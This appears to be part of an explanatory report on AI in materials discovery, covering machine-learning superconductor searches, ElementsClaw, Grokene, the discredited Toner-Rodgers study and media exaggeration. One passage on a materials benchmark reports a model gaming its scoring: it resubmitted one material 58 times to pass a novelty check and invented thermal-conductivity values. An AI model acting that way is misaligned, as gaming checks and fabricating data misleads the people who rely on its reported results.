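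Two other groups found superconductivity in YRu3B2 at almost the same time. *Bulk superconductivity in the kagome metal YRu3B2* (Gaggl, Misawa and colleagues, 2025) reports a Tc of 0.7 K, measured in Tokyo, again with three kinds of test. *YRu3B2* (Winiarski, Walczak and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.63 K, measured in Gdańsk. The Gdańsk group was partly following a different machine-learning study, which had predicted 2.1 K. The Tokyo group tried the compound because, unlike LaRu3Si2, it should keep an undistorted kagome lattice.

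Gaggl and colleagues point out that chemists had already made YRu3B2 by 1980 and tested it for superconductivity, but had cooled it only to 1.2 K, about half a degree too warm for it to superconduct. Machine learning gave researchers a good reason to test it again.

The screen contributed less to the second discovery, LuRu3B2. It had passed over the compound because some of the crystal's calculated vibrations suggested that it would distort when cold, but the researchers made it anyway. In their paper's abstract, they nevertheless credit the screen with predicting both compounds. TechNews' *人工幾十年只找到 20 種，AI 一出手就發現兩種室溫超導體新材料* (2026) called them room-temperature superconductors in its headline.

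### ElementsClaw

The search that found 158 known superconductors among 543 crystals was the first stage of a larger project, ElementsClaw. Its developers are at Renmin University of China, the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research arm. ElementsClaw is an agent, meaning a language model plans the work and calls on other programs to carry it out. Those programs are versions of Elements, a neural network trained on 125 million arrangements of atoms.

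After the literature search, the agent used the 543 verdicts to train a second model to classify crystals as superconductors or non-superconductors. It applied this model to the crystals without a verdict, removed those that were toxic, radioactive or unstable, and settled on two groups of metals, hafnium-zirconium-rhenium and zirconium-vanadium-rhenium. It then proposed specific compounds within those groups, including some not in any database.

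People steered the agent through repeated conversations, checked its reading of the literature by hand, and made and measured the samples. Li and colleagues describe eight compounds they tried to make.

| Compound | How the agent came to it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hf21Re25 | In a crystal database, with no record of superconductivity | Tc 2.5 K |
| HfZrRe4 | Generated by the model | Tc 5.9 K |
| HfZr3Re8 | Generated by the model | Tc 5.9 K |
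| Hf3ZrRe8 | Generated by the model | Tc 5.7 K |
| Zr4VRe7 | On GNoME's list, but with a different structure | Tc 3.5 K |
| Zr3ScRe8 | Chosen for its likeness to the earlier successes | Tc 6.5 K |
| Zr2VRe3 | High predicted Tc | No bulk superconductivity |
| HfZrRe | Predicted to be unstable, made as a check | Separated into a mixture |

The paper's summary counts four new superconductors and leaves out HfZr3Re8 and Hf3ZrRe8, which are close relatives of HfZrRe4. X-ray diffraction patterns matched the predicted structures. Magnetic measurements provide evidence of superconductivity in every case, and the team also reports that resistance fell to zero in Hf21Re25, HfZrRe4 and Zr3ScRe8. In Zr4VRe7, more than 70 per cent of the sample shielded itself from a magnetic field at 2 K. The results are believable for ordinary metals at ordinary pressure, but they all come from the team that built the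 agent.

Zr4VRe7 is also one of the few GNoME crystals with a measured property. GNoME's structure for it was wrong. ElementsClaw predicted a hexagonal structure with lower energy, and the sample was hexagonal.

In Zr2VRe3, the compound that failed, the magnetic signal corresponded to only 0.3 per cent of the sample, and a trace of another superconductor could produce a signal that small. Li and colleagues blame magnetic vanadium atoms, which can break up electron pairs and were not accounted for in the model's training data. This explanation is plausible; Zr4VRe7 also contains vanadium, but only half as large a share.

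Most of the new superconductors are close relatives of known ones. All except Hf21Re25 have two atoms of rhenium or vanadium for each atom of zirconium, hafnium or scandium. ZrRe2 and HfRe2, which the agent had listed as known superconductors, have the same ratio. ZrRe2 has a Tc of 6.4 K. HfZrRe4 has the composition of an equal blend of ZrRe2 and HfRe2, and Zr3ScRe8 has that of ZrRe2 with a quarter of the zirconium replaced by scandium. A metallurgist who knew the parent compounds would probably have expected these relatives to superconduct at a few kelvin.

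Zr3ScRe8 came from the largest search, in which the agent ran its models on 2.4 million crystals in 28 GPU-hours and flagged 68,000 as likely superconductors. Nearly all of the 68,000 are still predictions. Li and colleagues say that the result expands the known superconducting space "by orders of magnitude", comparing it with the standard database's roughly 2,000 ordered crystals, which have been measured as superconductors.

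The project's developers also report that the sorting model scores 0.996 out of 1 on AUC, a standard measure. This means that, given a random superconductor and a random non-superconductor from the test data, the model will almost always score the superconductor higher. The AUC does not measure how many of the 68,000 are superconductors. If the model wrongly flagged 2 per cent of non-superconductors, the same rate assumed before, it would produce about 48,000 false hits from 2.4 million crystals. The true rate of false hits could be much lower, but nobody can know until someone makes and tests a random sample of the list.

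According to Zhao Guangli's report in China Science Daily, *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* (2026), Rong Yu, who leads the AI-for-science work at DAMO Academy, described the four compounds as the first batch of superconductors discovered by an AI agent and verified by experiment. The word "agent" matters because the earlier kagome compounds also involved machine learning. The developers have released the predictions for all 2.4 million crystals, so other laboratories can test them.

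### Guided diffusion at the University of Florida

In *Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors*, a 2025 study at the University of Florida, half of the samples superconducted, but none was a crystal that the study's AI had proposed. Prakash, Gibson and colleagues trained the diffusion model DiffCSP on about two million calculated crystals, then on 7,183 with a calculated Tc.

The second round of training let the team specify a target Tc. At each step, the model calculates how to move the atoms with and without the target, and the program amplifies the difference between the two results. When the team set a target of 10 K, the predicted values shifted towards 10 K. When it set a target of 110 K, far above anything in the training data, the model still produced crystals with a low Tc. That failure is reasonable, but it suggests that setting a room-temperature target will not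 be enough for this kind of model to find a room-temperature superconductor.

The team generated 200,000 structures and filtered them.

| Filter | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Unique and new | 34,027 |
| Metals that could form from their elements | 20,994 |
| Predicted Tc above 5 K | 10,877 |
| Within 0.2 electronvolts per atom of the hull, by DFT | 6,173 |
| Vibrations show no sign of collapse | 1,818 |
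| Tc above 5 K in a full DFT calculation | 773 |

The limit of 0.2 electronvolts per atom is generous, twice what Microsoft used for MatterGen. The team then cut the list down for practical reasons. They kept compounds of three elements, left out radioactive technetium, and chose metals they could melt together without any boiling away. They also dropped variants of a well-studied family of niobium alloys. The model had predicted a Tc of 36 K for one of these, Nb6GaSi, but a 1982 study of similar material had found less than 21 K. Only two of the remaining compounds lay on or below the hull. The team attempted both, along with 16 others.

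A quick magnetic test showed superconductivity above 4.2 K in nine of the 18 samples. The highest Tc was 9.7 K, in Nb2TaZr, for which a calculation with the usual Coulomb term had predicted 19.6 K. X-ray diffraction showed that the samples were mostly disordered alloys or mixtures of known compounds, many of which were already known to superconduct. Alloys of niobium and zirconium have a Tc of about 8 to 11 K, which is enough to explain the Nb2TaZr result. The sample with the formula Re4TaZr contained ZrRe2, the parent of several ElementsClaw compounds.

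MoNbTa2 and MoNb2Ta, the two compounds calculated to lie on or below the hull, also formed disordered structures, and neither superconducted above 4.2 K. Their predicted Tc was about 7 K with a Coulomb term of 0.10 but about 2 K with a term of 0.21, so the test may have stopped at too high a temperature to detect superconductivity.

Prakash and colleagues reported all this plainly. Without the X-ray measurements, they could have announced nine new superconductors. Their work also shows that a computational "hit rate" means little by itself. They calculated that 2.3 per cent of their unique structures passed every filter, compared with 0.017 per cent in an earlier search that swapped elements in known crystals. The 18 attempts at synthesis gave no sign that this 135-fold improvement carried over to the laboratory.

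In November 2026, several of the same researchers tried to address the disorder. In *Towards Experimentally Realizable Superconductors with Disorder-Aware Guided Diffusion*, Valentini, Di Gianluca and colleagues (2026) added the disorder model from Jakob and colleagues so that they could target a high Tc and an ordered crystal at once. They generated 5,000 structures with each setting.

| What the team asked for | Median predicted Tc | Predicted to be ordered | Ordered, with a Tc above 5 K |
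|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 1.5 K | 18.2% | 2.4% |
| High Tc | 8.5 K | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| Order | 1.0 K | 68.2% | 7.8% |
| Both | 4.1 K | 56.5% | 18.1% |

Asking only for a high Tc halved the share of crystals that were likely to be ordered. The 2025 search had therefore been steering towards compounds that would not form as predicted. Asking for both a high Tc and order raised the share of crystals with both from 2.4 to 18.1 per cent, although the table's figures for Tc and order are all model predictions.

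Valentini and colleagues also compared their method with plain element swapping, starting from about 100,000 structures each time. The guided model's stable candidates were nearly three times as likely to have a predicted Tc above 5 K. But swapping generated many more new candidates, and at least as many of them were both stable and above 5 K. If computing time is plentiful, the older method is little worse. The guided model's advantage would matter more if its candidates were also easier to make, but testing that requires synthesizing them.

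### Grokene

The boldest of these proposals has the least evidence behind it. *AI-Guided Computational Design of a Room-Temperature, Ambient-Pressure Superconductor Candidate* (DEARDAO DeSci Collaborative Team and Ding, January 2026) proposed Grokene, a material based on graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms. DEARDAO is a "decentralised science" project that uses the Solana blockchain, and Yanhuai Ding works at Xiangtan University in China. They named the material after Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and say they selected it using a version of Grok-3 further trained on the Materials Project database.

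In Grokene, a regular pattern of extra atoms sits just above the carbon sheet. The paper describes them as an analogue of potassium. It gives a coupling of 3.8, an average vibration temperature of 1,650 K and a Coulomb term of 0.10. Putting these numbers into the formula does give 325 K, and a fuller version of the theory gives 310 K.

The inputs are harder to accept because they conflict with other figures in the paper. The formula uses an average vibration energy equivalent to 1,650 K, but elsewhere the paper gives the average for the vibrations that matter for pairing as about 80 thousandths of an electronvolt, or about 930 K. The formula's average gives extra weight to slow vibrations, so it cannot be higher than 930 K. With that value, the formula gives a Tc of about 180 K. The paper also uses a coupling of 3.8, which is extremely strong, but its figure for the energy that binds the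 electron pairs is typical of weak coupling.

Even on the paper's own figures, a single layer of Grokene would not superconduct at room temperature. In a very thin sheet, electrons can form pairs at one temperature but move in step only at a lower one, the Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless (BKT) temperature. Resistance vanishes only below the lower temperature, which depends on how many paired electrons there are and how heavy they behave:

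T_BKT = πħ²n / (8kₘ), where kₘ = k × m*

Here n is the number of superconducting electrons per unit area, m* their effective mass, ħ the reduced Planck constant and k Boltzmann's constant. The paper gives 120 K, with an uncertainty of 30 K, but its stated inputs give about 93 K, just inside that range. Both figures are below the 151 K that the mercury cuprate has reached at ambient pressure. DEARDAO DeSci Collaborative Team and Ding suggest that stacking two layers could raise the limit to between 180 and 200 K. They call this estimate preliminary, and it is still about 100 degrees short of room temperature.

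Nobody has reported making Grokene. The paper outlines a plan to expose graphene to alkali-metal vapour and measure the result, but it reports no sample or measurements. The closest real material it mentions, two layers of graphene with calcium between them, has a Tc of 5.7 K. The project recorded its files on a blockchain, which can show whether anyone has altered them but not whether the calculation is right. *Generating is not discovering* (2026) proposes a physics test for candidates like this, with pass marks fixed in advance.

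### Periodic Labs

Periodic Labs is a well-funded American company that combines AI with automated laboratories. Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI, and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk, one of the leaders of GNoME, founded it in 2025. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* describes a high-temperature superconductor as the company's main goal, and Dataconomy's *Periodic Labs raises 300m for AI robotic labs* (2025) reported that new superconductors would be its first focus. The company appears not to have announced a new superconductor by early December 2026.

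## Whether AI has made materials research more productive

AI has clearly made it faster to propose materials. ElementsClaw, for example, scored 2.4 million crystals in 28 GPU-hours, but its developers reported trying to make only eight compounds. It is much less clear whether laboratories now make more new materials than they would without AI, or whether more of those materials end up in products. In late 2024, one paper seemed to show that AI had increased all three.

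### The Toner-Rodgers paper

In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a randomised trial at the research laboratory of a large, unnamed American company. By his account, the company gave 1,018 scientists in 221 teams an AI tool that proposed compounds with the properties they specified. The company randomly assigned the teams to receive it in three waves about six months apart, starting in May 2022, so he could compare teams that had the tool with similar teams still waiting for it.

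That is a good design because it avoids comparing keen early users with everyone else. The definition of success was also strict, since a material counted as discovered only when the laboratory added it to a database of compounds it considered fit for products.

Toner-Rodgers reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials, filed 39 per cent more patent applications and produced 17 per cent more product prototypes. The most productive tenth of scientists raised their output by 81 per cent, while the bottom third gained little. He said this was because the best scientists could tell which suggestions were worth testing, while others wasted time on false positives. In a survey, 82 per cent said they were less satisfied with their work.

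Two of MIT's best-known economists praised the paper. Daron Acemoglu, who had just shared a Nobel prize, called it "fantastic", and David Autor said he was "floored". *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (Dugan and Lahart, 2025), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that testimony to Congress cited the paper the month it appeared and that *Nature* highlighted it soon afterwards.

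In January 2025 Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, wrote to Acemoglu and Autor with doubts about the tool. He thought it sounded too advanced for its supposed date, and he expected a company with such valuable software to boast about it. Microsoft did not present MatterGen, which works similarly, until late 2023. At the end of January the glassmaker Corning complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization about the domain corningresearch.com. The organization found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it.

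Acemoglu and Autor took the matter to MIT's discipline committee in February. The committee kept its work confidential, so others kept citing the paper. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists citations by the Congressional Research Service in March and the European Central Bank in April.

On 16 May MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". According to MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), the university had told the author to withdraw the paper from the preprint server arXiv, but he had not done so. The server later removed it. An editor's note to *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), an Atlantic podcast episode about the study, quotes arXiv's reasons, which were doubts about the data and incomplete ethics approval.

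MIT has not published the outcome of its review, though it said its announcement was a way to limit "the effects of misconduct". Toner-Rodgers, who had left the university by then, told fellow students that the data were real, but that he had faked an agreement to use them after the company tried to pull out. Corning and 3M, the only American materials companies Elkan could think of with enough scientists, told the Journal that they had run no such trial and given Toner-Rodgers no data.

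Dugan and Lahart also compared drafts. The number of teams changed from 421 in the April 2024 draft to 221 in the September draft, and the share of idea generation done by AI changed from "more than three-quarters" to 57 per cent. The first change could be a typing error and the second could come from a new analysis, so these differences are weaker evidence than the companies' denials.

A materials scientist might have become suspicious sooner than the economists did. Ben Shindel pointed out in his blog post *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* (The BS Detector, 2025) that very few companies have a thousand people discovering materials, let alone spread fairly evenly across metals, polymers, ceramics and biomaterials. Nearly every result was also clear and statistically significant, which is rare in such a complicated trial.

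The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. It classed 64 per cent of the new materials as crystals, yet only 51 per cent of the scientists worked on metals, ceramics or glasses. Glasses are not crystals, and the metals specialists supposedly made the fewest discoveries. Some polymers and biomaterials are crystalline, so the numbers are not impossible, but they needed an explanation.

Toner-Rodgers had called his study the first causal evidence of AI's effect on real-world research and development, and nothing comparable appears to have replaced it. No controlled trial at a working laboratory has measured how much AI helps materials scientists, though the loss of the paper does not show that it fails to help them. The remaining evidence is mostly benchmarks, success rates from individual projects, and companies' accounts of their own speed.

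### Computed materials without recipes

One of these benchmarks, *Material Discovery Bench* (2026), tests whether language models can both find a material and explain how to make it. It comes from Discovered Materials, a company that searches for semiconductor materials. Chipmakers want to stack memory on top of processors, but the insulating layers between them trap heat, so the models have to find an insulator that conducts heat well, responds weakly to electric fields and is reasonably stiff.

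The crystal must also be dynamically stable, meaning that its own vibrations would not make it collapse. This condition is easier to meet than lying on the hull, since a dynamically stable crystal can still have a strong tendency to decompose into other compounds.

The company tested seven models, which together produced more than 500 computed materials. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 4.0 per run. A language model then graded each recipe against criteria written by specialists in growing thin films. The company published a breakdown for four of the models:

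| Model | Computed materials per run | New materials submitted | Recipe critically flawed | Could try, unlikely to work | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 80 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 222 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 43 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 160 | 88% | 12% | 0% |

The 1 per cent is a single recipe, the only one from any of the seven models that was plausible, meaning that a reviewer would be willing to try it. The company says it is trying to make the material.

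Some models also inflated their totals. In an earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted one material 58 times by describing it with larger and larger repeating units, which the novelty check treated as different crystals. In another run the model made up a thermal conductivity for 15 submissions in a row.

These scores come from one difficult task, designed by a company that hopes to profit from such searches, and they are also becoming out of date. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1*, reports that the newer Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 per cent on a general test of scientific computing, compared with 24.7 per cent for Fable 5. It would probably do better on materials too, but it is hard to guess by how much. GPT-5.6 Sol, which led the materials benchmark, came slightly behind Fable 5 on the general test, so a model's rank on one test is a poor guide to its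 rank on the other.

Other researchers are working directly on synthesis recipes. *How generative AI can help scientists synthesize complex materials* (Winn, 2026) describes DiffSyn, an MIT model that suggests ways to make a given material. In *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, Smit and Garcia (2026) doubt that more computing alone will be enough, because data on materials are scarce and synthesis is complicated. They argue that AI has to be combined with chemical knowledge.

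### How much time automated laboratories save

Robots can run experiments quickly. Khan (2026), in *How AI and Automation Are Changing Materials Discovery*, describes a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool that ran 688 experiments in eight days to improve a mixture that uses light to drive a chemical reaction. The Berlin company Dunia Innovations reports more than 2,500 tests of additives for supercapacitors, devices that store electric charge. The best formulation stored 45 per cent more. Both projects improved mixtures, which is a more promising job for a robot than looking for unknown crystals because every experiment gives a usable number.

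Work by Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in chemistry, is a good example of a shorter search for a recipe. He works on metal–organic frameworks (MOFs), porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms. Zhang Yi's *科研范式因时而变，“为何出发”始终不变* (2026) reports that a language model gave Yaghi's laboratory 96 sets of conditions for crystallising possible new materials. Robots tested them, and the results guided the next round. Within a month the materials crystallised much better. Yaghi's team would have expected this to take years by trial and error.

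The boldest comparison comes from Joseph Krause, chief executive of the American company Radical AI, who therefore has an interest in the answer. According to Krause (2026), in *New materials can cost 10 years and up to $100 million*, researchers worldwide reported experiments on 3,493 high-entropy alloys, which mix several metals in similar amounts, over 22 years. His automated laboratory "found" 300 in 16 weeks. That is

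The whole field averaged about 3 alloys a week (3,493 over 22 years), while one laboratory averaged about 19 a week (300 over 16 weeks).

The worldwide figure includes only alloys that people studied and published, and researchers may spend months on the properties of one alloy. A robot that varies the proportions of the same few metals can produce new compositions much faster, but this reveals less about each one. The two figures therefore don't show that one laboratory is working six times as fast as everybody else combined.

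None of these examples includes a control group. Yaghi's "years" is an estimate, and working 10 to 100 times faster is the Berkeley researchers' goal. A fair test would give chemists with and without the system the same targets, budget and deadline. It would also count the time people spend checking the results, which has been considerable at the A-Lab.

### From the laboratory to a product

A new material usually takes 10 to 20 years to get from the laboratory into engineering use, according to Zhang Zengzhi, secretary-general of the Chinese Materials Research Society. In 2011 the United States began the Materials Genome Initiative to halve both the time and the cost, and China later set itself the same goal. Zhang told Guangming Daily that neither cut has generally happened (Zhan Yuan, *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗*, 2026). He is still optimistic and expects AI to fundamentally change how materials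 research works.

Faster searching shortens only the first part of this period. Suppose a material takes 15 years to reach the market, including three to find it. Making the search ten times faster saves 2.7 years, or 18 per cent. Even an instant search would leave 12 years of testing, scaling up and finding customers, so AI would have to speed up those steps too to halve the total. Yaghi thinks it can. He told Zheng Xinwei (2026), in *AI能解题不等于推动数学前进” 诺奖、菲尔兹奖得主热议AI*, that commercialisation is slow because each step involves many choices that researchers make by intuition, and he wants to turn those choices into a science.

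Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel prize in physics for work on graphene, said at a forum in Shanghai in autumn 2026 that AI had been very active in materials discovery for five or six years but that he had seen no major breakthrough. He added that many people were still exploring new models. Yet the main message of a lecture he had given that March, according to AI4I's *AI for Materials Design* (2026), was that AI would transform the search for materials.

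Jürgen Caro, a chemist in Hannover, told Guangming Daily that the field has the wrong priority. He said chemists already know of more than 100,000 MOF structures and need to keep those working in the presence of moisture and impurities rather than find 100,000 more.

Developers can fairly say it is too early to expect products, since GNoME's crystals date from 2023 and on Zhang Zengzhi's timetable even the quickest would reach the market around 2033. That does not excuse weak results at earlier stages. Making a compound and measuring its properties can take weeks, so chemists could have tested far more predictions in three years than they have. Novoselov seems right that the AI-proposed materials made so far are mostly modest variations on known ones, or have properties that are not yet useful.

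The furthest advanced examples are at very different stages:

| Material | What AI contributed | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Heat-conducting insulator from Material Discovery Bench | Proposed the crystal and a recipe | Computed; the company is trying to make it |
| Calcium–ruthenium oxide | Predictions from which people chose six targets | Made and identified |
| Molecule for flow batteries | Predicted the molecule | Property measured, but not soluble enough |
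| YRu3B2, a superconductor below 1 K | Picked it out in a screen | Property measured by three groups |
| Radical AI's material for hypersonic aircraft | Ran the search in an automated laboratory | Property measured, according to the company |
| Yaghi's water-harvesting MOFs | Helped adjust the molecular structure | Tested in a portable device in the desert |

Helix, a science magazine at Northwestern University, describes the calcium–ruthenium oxide as the only new crystal that researchers reported from six targets. The battery molecule, an older case, shows why one excellent property is rarely enough. In 2021, the American Physical Society reported that it lasted 1,000 times longer than earlier organic candidates for flow batteries, which store energy in liquids. But it did not dissolve well, which a molecule must do to be useful in these batteries.

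As of December 2026, no crystal that one of these AI systems first proposed appears to be on sale. Companies do not always reveal what their products contain or how they found it, so a few could have gone unnoticed, most likely improved mixtures like Dunia's.

Yaghi's MOFs have come closest. Sun (2025) reports that his group used ChatGPT to help refine them and that the resulting device drew drinking water from desert air at 15 per cent humidity. Yaghi called this the first time AI-designed materials had directly improved human life. His team has since designed an industrial prototype meant to produce 4,000 litres a day. Zheng describes the prototype as still on its way to market and does not say whether it uses the material ChatGPT helped refine. Yaghi's group was already collecting water from air with MOFs years before ChatGPT existed.

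## How announcements are worded, amplified and corrected

Most people first hear of a new material in a headline. By then the researchers, a press officer, a reporter and an editor may all have reworded the claim. Comparing their versions shows at which step it became stronger.

### Google DeepMind's "800 years"

In the GNoME paper, Merchant and colleagues wrote that the system had found 2.2 million structures "below the current convex hull", a precise statement about calculated energies. In the next sentence they called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity", so the grand tone of the news coverage was already in the paper.

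In the company's blog post, Merchant and Cubuk went further. The "stable materials" became "technologically viable materials", although the post gave no measured property for any of them. They also described the 2.2 million crystals as "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". They did not explain this figure, but it apparently comes from a comparison with the 28,000 materials that earlier computer searches had found in a decade:

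2,200,000 / 28,000 ≈ 79 decades, or about 790 years.

The 800 years measure how long older software would have taken, which has little to do with the pace of laboratory work. The division also mixes two kinds of crystal, because the 28,000 were additions to the hull, while most of GNoME's 2.2 million did not stay on it. Counting only the 381,000 that stayed gives 136 years.

The Independent's *DeepMind's AI discovers '800 years' worth of knowledge'* and NDTV's *Google DeepMind Discovers "800 Years' Worth Of Knowledge"* both reported that GNoME had bypassed centuries of "painstaking experimentation". Merchant and Cubuk had used those words to describe the months of work that can go into a single crystal. Both articles turned a comparison between two generations of software into a comparison with centuries of laboratory work.

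Descriptions of the 736 crystals that other people had made changed in a similar way. The chemists had not used GNoME's predictions, and Merchant and Cubuk correctly described the syntheses as independent, concurrent work. But The Independent reported that outside researchers had "tested DeepMind's breakthrough" by making the crystals, and Silicon Republic's *DeepMind discovers millions of potential materials using AI* (2023) reported that researchers had used the model to create them.

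Silicon Republic's headline was one of the more careful ones, because the word "potential" marks the materials as candidates. Counting candidates as discoveries is the easiest way to inflate a materials claim, since a computer can generate millions of them. At the other extreme, TechRadar's *Google's AI powerhouse finds millions of new crystals* added that the crystals "could change the fate of humanity forever".

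News reports can exaggerate criticism too. In April 2024 The Stack wrote that Cheetham and Seshadri had "ruthlessly dismissed" DeepMind's claim and called the whole database a mess. The two chemists had actually asked for a better-organised list and thought the underlying approach was sound. The Stack also dated the announcement two months too early and discussed the errors alongside those of chatbots, though GNoME is not a language model.

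### Two superconductors near one kelvin

Albu Mustaf and colleagues gave the critical temperatures of the kagome superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2 in the summary of their paper, as 0.81 K and 0.95 K respectively. Both compounds must be colder than the liquid helium in a hospital scanner, which is at 4.2 K, to superconduct.

In the title and summary of its June 2026 press release, Aalto University promised "a substantial step towards realising massive energy efficiency gains" but did not give the temperatures at which the compounds work. In *How to search for a material that does not yet exist*, the university said they work at one kelvin, "far from room temperature".

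News sites then had to choose between a result that sounds minor and a goal that sounds exciting:

- Xinhua's *研究人员借助AI技术发现两种新型超导体* (2026) had a sober headline, "Researchers use AI to discover two new superconductors". The Chinese state news agency wrote of new hope for room-temperature superconductors and never gave the critical temperatures.
- ECOticias' *The search for room-temperature superconductors just got a huge boost* (2026) put the goal in the headline, but its first section was called "Not room temperature yet" and gave both figures.
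- Techno-Science.net's *Grâce à l'IA, découverte de supraconducteurs à température ambiante ?* (2026) asked whether AI had led to the discovery of room-temperature superconductors. The article did not answer the question or give the temperatures.
- TechNews, in Taiwan, dropped the question mark and announced two room-temperature superconductors.

The English web address of the TechNews page refers to "the search for" room-temperature superconductors, almost the same words as the ECOticias headline. If TechNews adapted its Taiwanese headline from that one, it introduced the false claim by leaving out "the search for".

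A number in the same story also changed from one outlet to another. ECOticias, citing Aalto, reported that physicists knew of more than 7,000 superconductors but had predicted only about 20 of them from theory. Techno-Science.net reported instead that the calculations had been done for only about 20 materials. TechNews said in its headline that people had found only 20 superconductors in decades, whereas AI had found two at its first attempt.

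Naming the distant goal instead of the result misleads readers even when every word is true. But the editors had grounds for mentioning room temperature, because the work came out of SuperC, a research consortium whose logo includes the words "Room Temperature Superconductivity 2033". Aalto University's *Professor Päivi Törmä and the SuperC consortium pursue room-temperature superconductivity* lists four Finnish foundations among the consortium's supporters. A group that has raised money for a goal has good reason to mention that goal whenever it reports progress, and without it most readers would not know why anyone was studying a metal that superconducts below one kelvin.

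Some mistakes about temperature are simple slips. The McGill Daily, a student newspaper, wrote in *LK-99*, an article about internet hype outrunning science, that niobium–titanium needs a temperature of "just 11°C" to superconduct. The writer probably meant 11 kelvin, or −262 °C. The printed figure would mean that the material superconducts at an ordinary outdoor temperature.

### Who made the discovery

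In July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported in a headline that Alibaba's "AI agent unearths 4 new superconductors". In the article, *Can Alibaba's AI transform superconducting materials discovery?*, Chang (2026) attributed the claim to Alibaba's research arm and added that laboratory experiments had later verified the compounds. The headline does not mention the people who steered the agent, checked its reading and made the samples.

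AI companies encourage this way of writing. *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (O'Donnell, 2026) describes how they present their systems as discoverers rather than as instruments like a microscope. In the article's example, from biology, Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 that 950 copies of its Claude model, working together for 21 hours, had made its new laboratory's first discovery. They had found a previously undescribed pattern of repeats around a known enzyme, which the company likened to the pattern that led to the gene-editing method CRISPR. One biologist objected that finding such clusters is often the easy part, and the chairman of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. O'Donnell accepts that narrowing down a huge search is valuable in itself but wants a clearer standard for what counts as a discovery.

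The companies have a reasonable argument for crediting their programs with discoveries. If a program picks out a compound that no person had considered, and the compound then superconducts, calling the program a mere instrument understates what it did. People also credit the theorist who predicts a particle, not only the team that detects it. But a headline has room for one subject, and the company that sells the program usually chooses it. With GNoME, each institution emphasized the part it had funded. Berkeley Lab stressed that DeepMind had trained the system on data and methods that the lab's Materials Project had developed over a decade.

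### Where exaggeration starts

The best-known study of this question concerns health research. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014, in the medical journal *The BMJ*), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 and compared each with the scientific paper behind it and the news stories that followed, 668 in all. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went beyond what the paper said.

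| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories, after an exaggerated release | News stories, after an accurate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A cause claimed from a mere association | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from research on animals | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The researchers also found little evidence that exaggerated releases attracted more coverage, so universities may gain less from overstatement than they expect. Because the study was observational, it cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and reporters may have independently exaggerated the same findings. But newspapers often work closely from press releases, and the gaps in the table are very large.

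Nobody appears to have done a similar count for materials science, where the typical overstatements are different. DeepMind's "800 years" fits the pattern, since the company used the phrase first and reporters copied it. The kagome story fits less well, because Aalto's release was enthusiastic but the outright false claim appeared in a headline several steps later.

### What each party gains

A laboratory that announces a discovery attracts funders, recruits and future collaborators. Its university gets publicity. Journals compete for papers that other scientists will cite and newspapers will cover. *Nature* published both of Ranga Dias's claims of room-temperature superconductivity, the second after retracting the first. News sites earn money from each visit, and a headline about superconductivity at room temperature draws more visitors than one about superconductivity at one kelvin. The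 harm from a mistake comes months or years later, and often falls on the people who have to check the claim.

Investors have to decide even earlier. Periodic Labs raised 300 million dollars in its 2025 seed round, normally the first and smallest round of funding, before it had announced any material. One of its founders, Cubuk, had co-written the "800 years" post. A famous result helps a scientist raise money, though nothing suggests that he wrote the post with a company in mind.

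The British company CuspAI, founded in 2024, raised $450 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2.6 billion. According to *贝索斯用AI寻找下一块硅* (2026), by the Chinese outlet Zimubang, the backers include Jeff Bezos's investment firm and a British government fund. CuspAI had not announced a landmark material or put an AI-designed material into industrial production. Its most advanced commercial project was a search for substances that remove PFAS, a group of long-lasting pollutants, from water. The company said its software had narrowed about 300 trillion possible structures to 20 candidates, which were still being tested.

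Zimubang argues that investors were paying for the possibility that many industries will one day use CuspAI's system. More than 45 partners, including Nvidia and Hyundai, had joined a programme that the company launched alongside the funding. That is a sensible way to invest. Leaving aside delay and the cost of later funding, a 5 per cent chance of a company worth 52 billion dollars is worth

0.05 × 52 billion = 2.6 billion dollars.

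An investor can pay the full price while thinking that the company will probably fail. A large funding round is therefore evidence of how much success would be worth, but only weak evidence that the company has found anything.

### How LK-99 spread

LK-99 drew far more public attention than Dias's lutetium hydride, which had appeared in *Nature* only four months earlier. It did so with little publicity behind it, having neither a press release from a famous university nor a paper in a journal that most physicists read. One likely reason is that the Korean team had a video. Almost anyone can watch a flake tilt over a magnet and feel that they have seen evidence. The recipe was also simple enough for amateurs to try.

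Andrew McCalip, an engineer at Varda Space in California, streamed his attempt to make LK-99 live. A Russian scientist who posted as Iris Alexandra described making a tiny fragment at home. Volunteers kept running lists of who was trying, who had failed and who had a flake that moved over a magnet. On 1 August 2023, a clip from Huazhong University of Science and Technology that showed another flake standing up over a magnet spread within hours.

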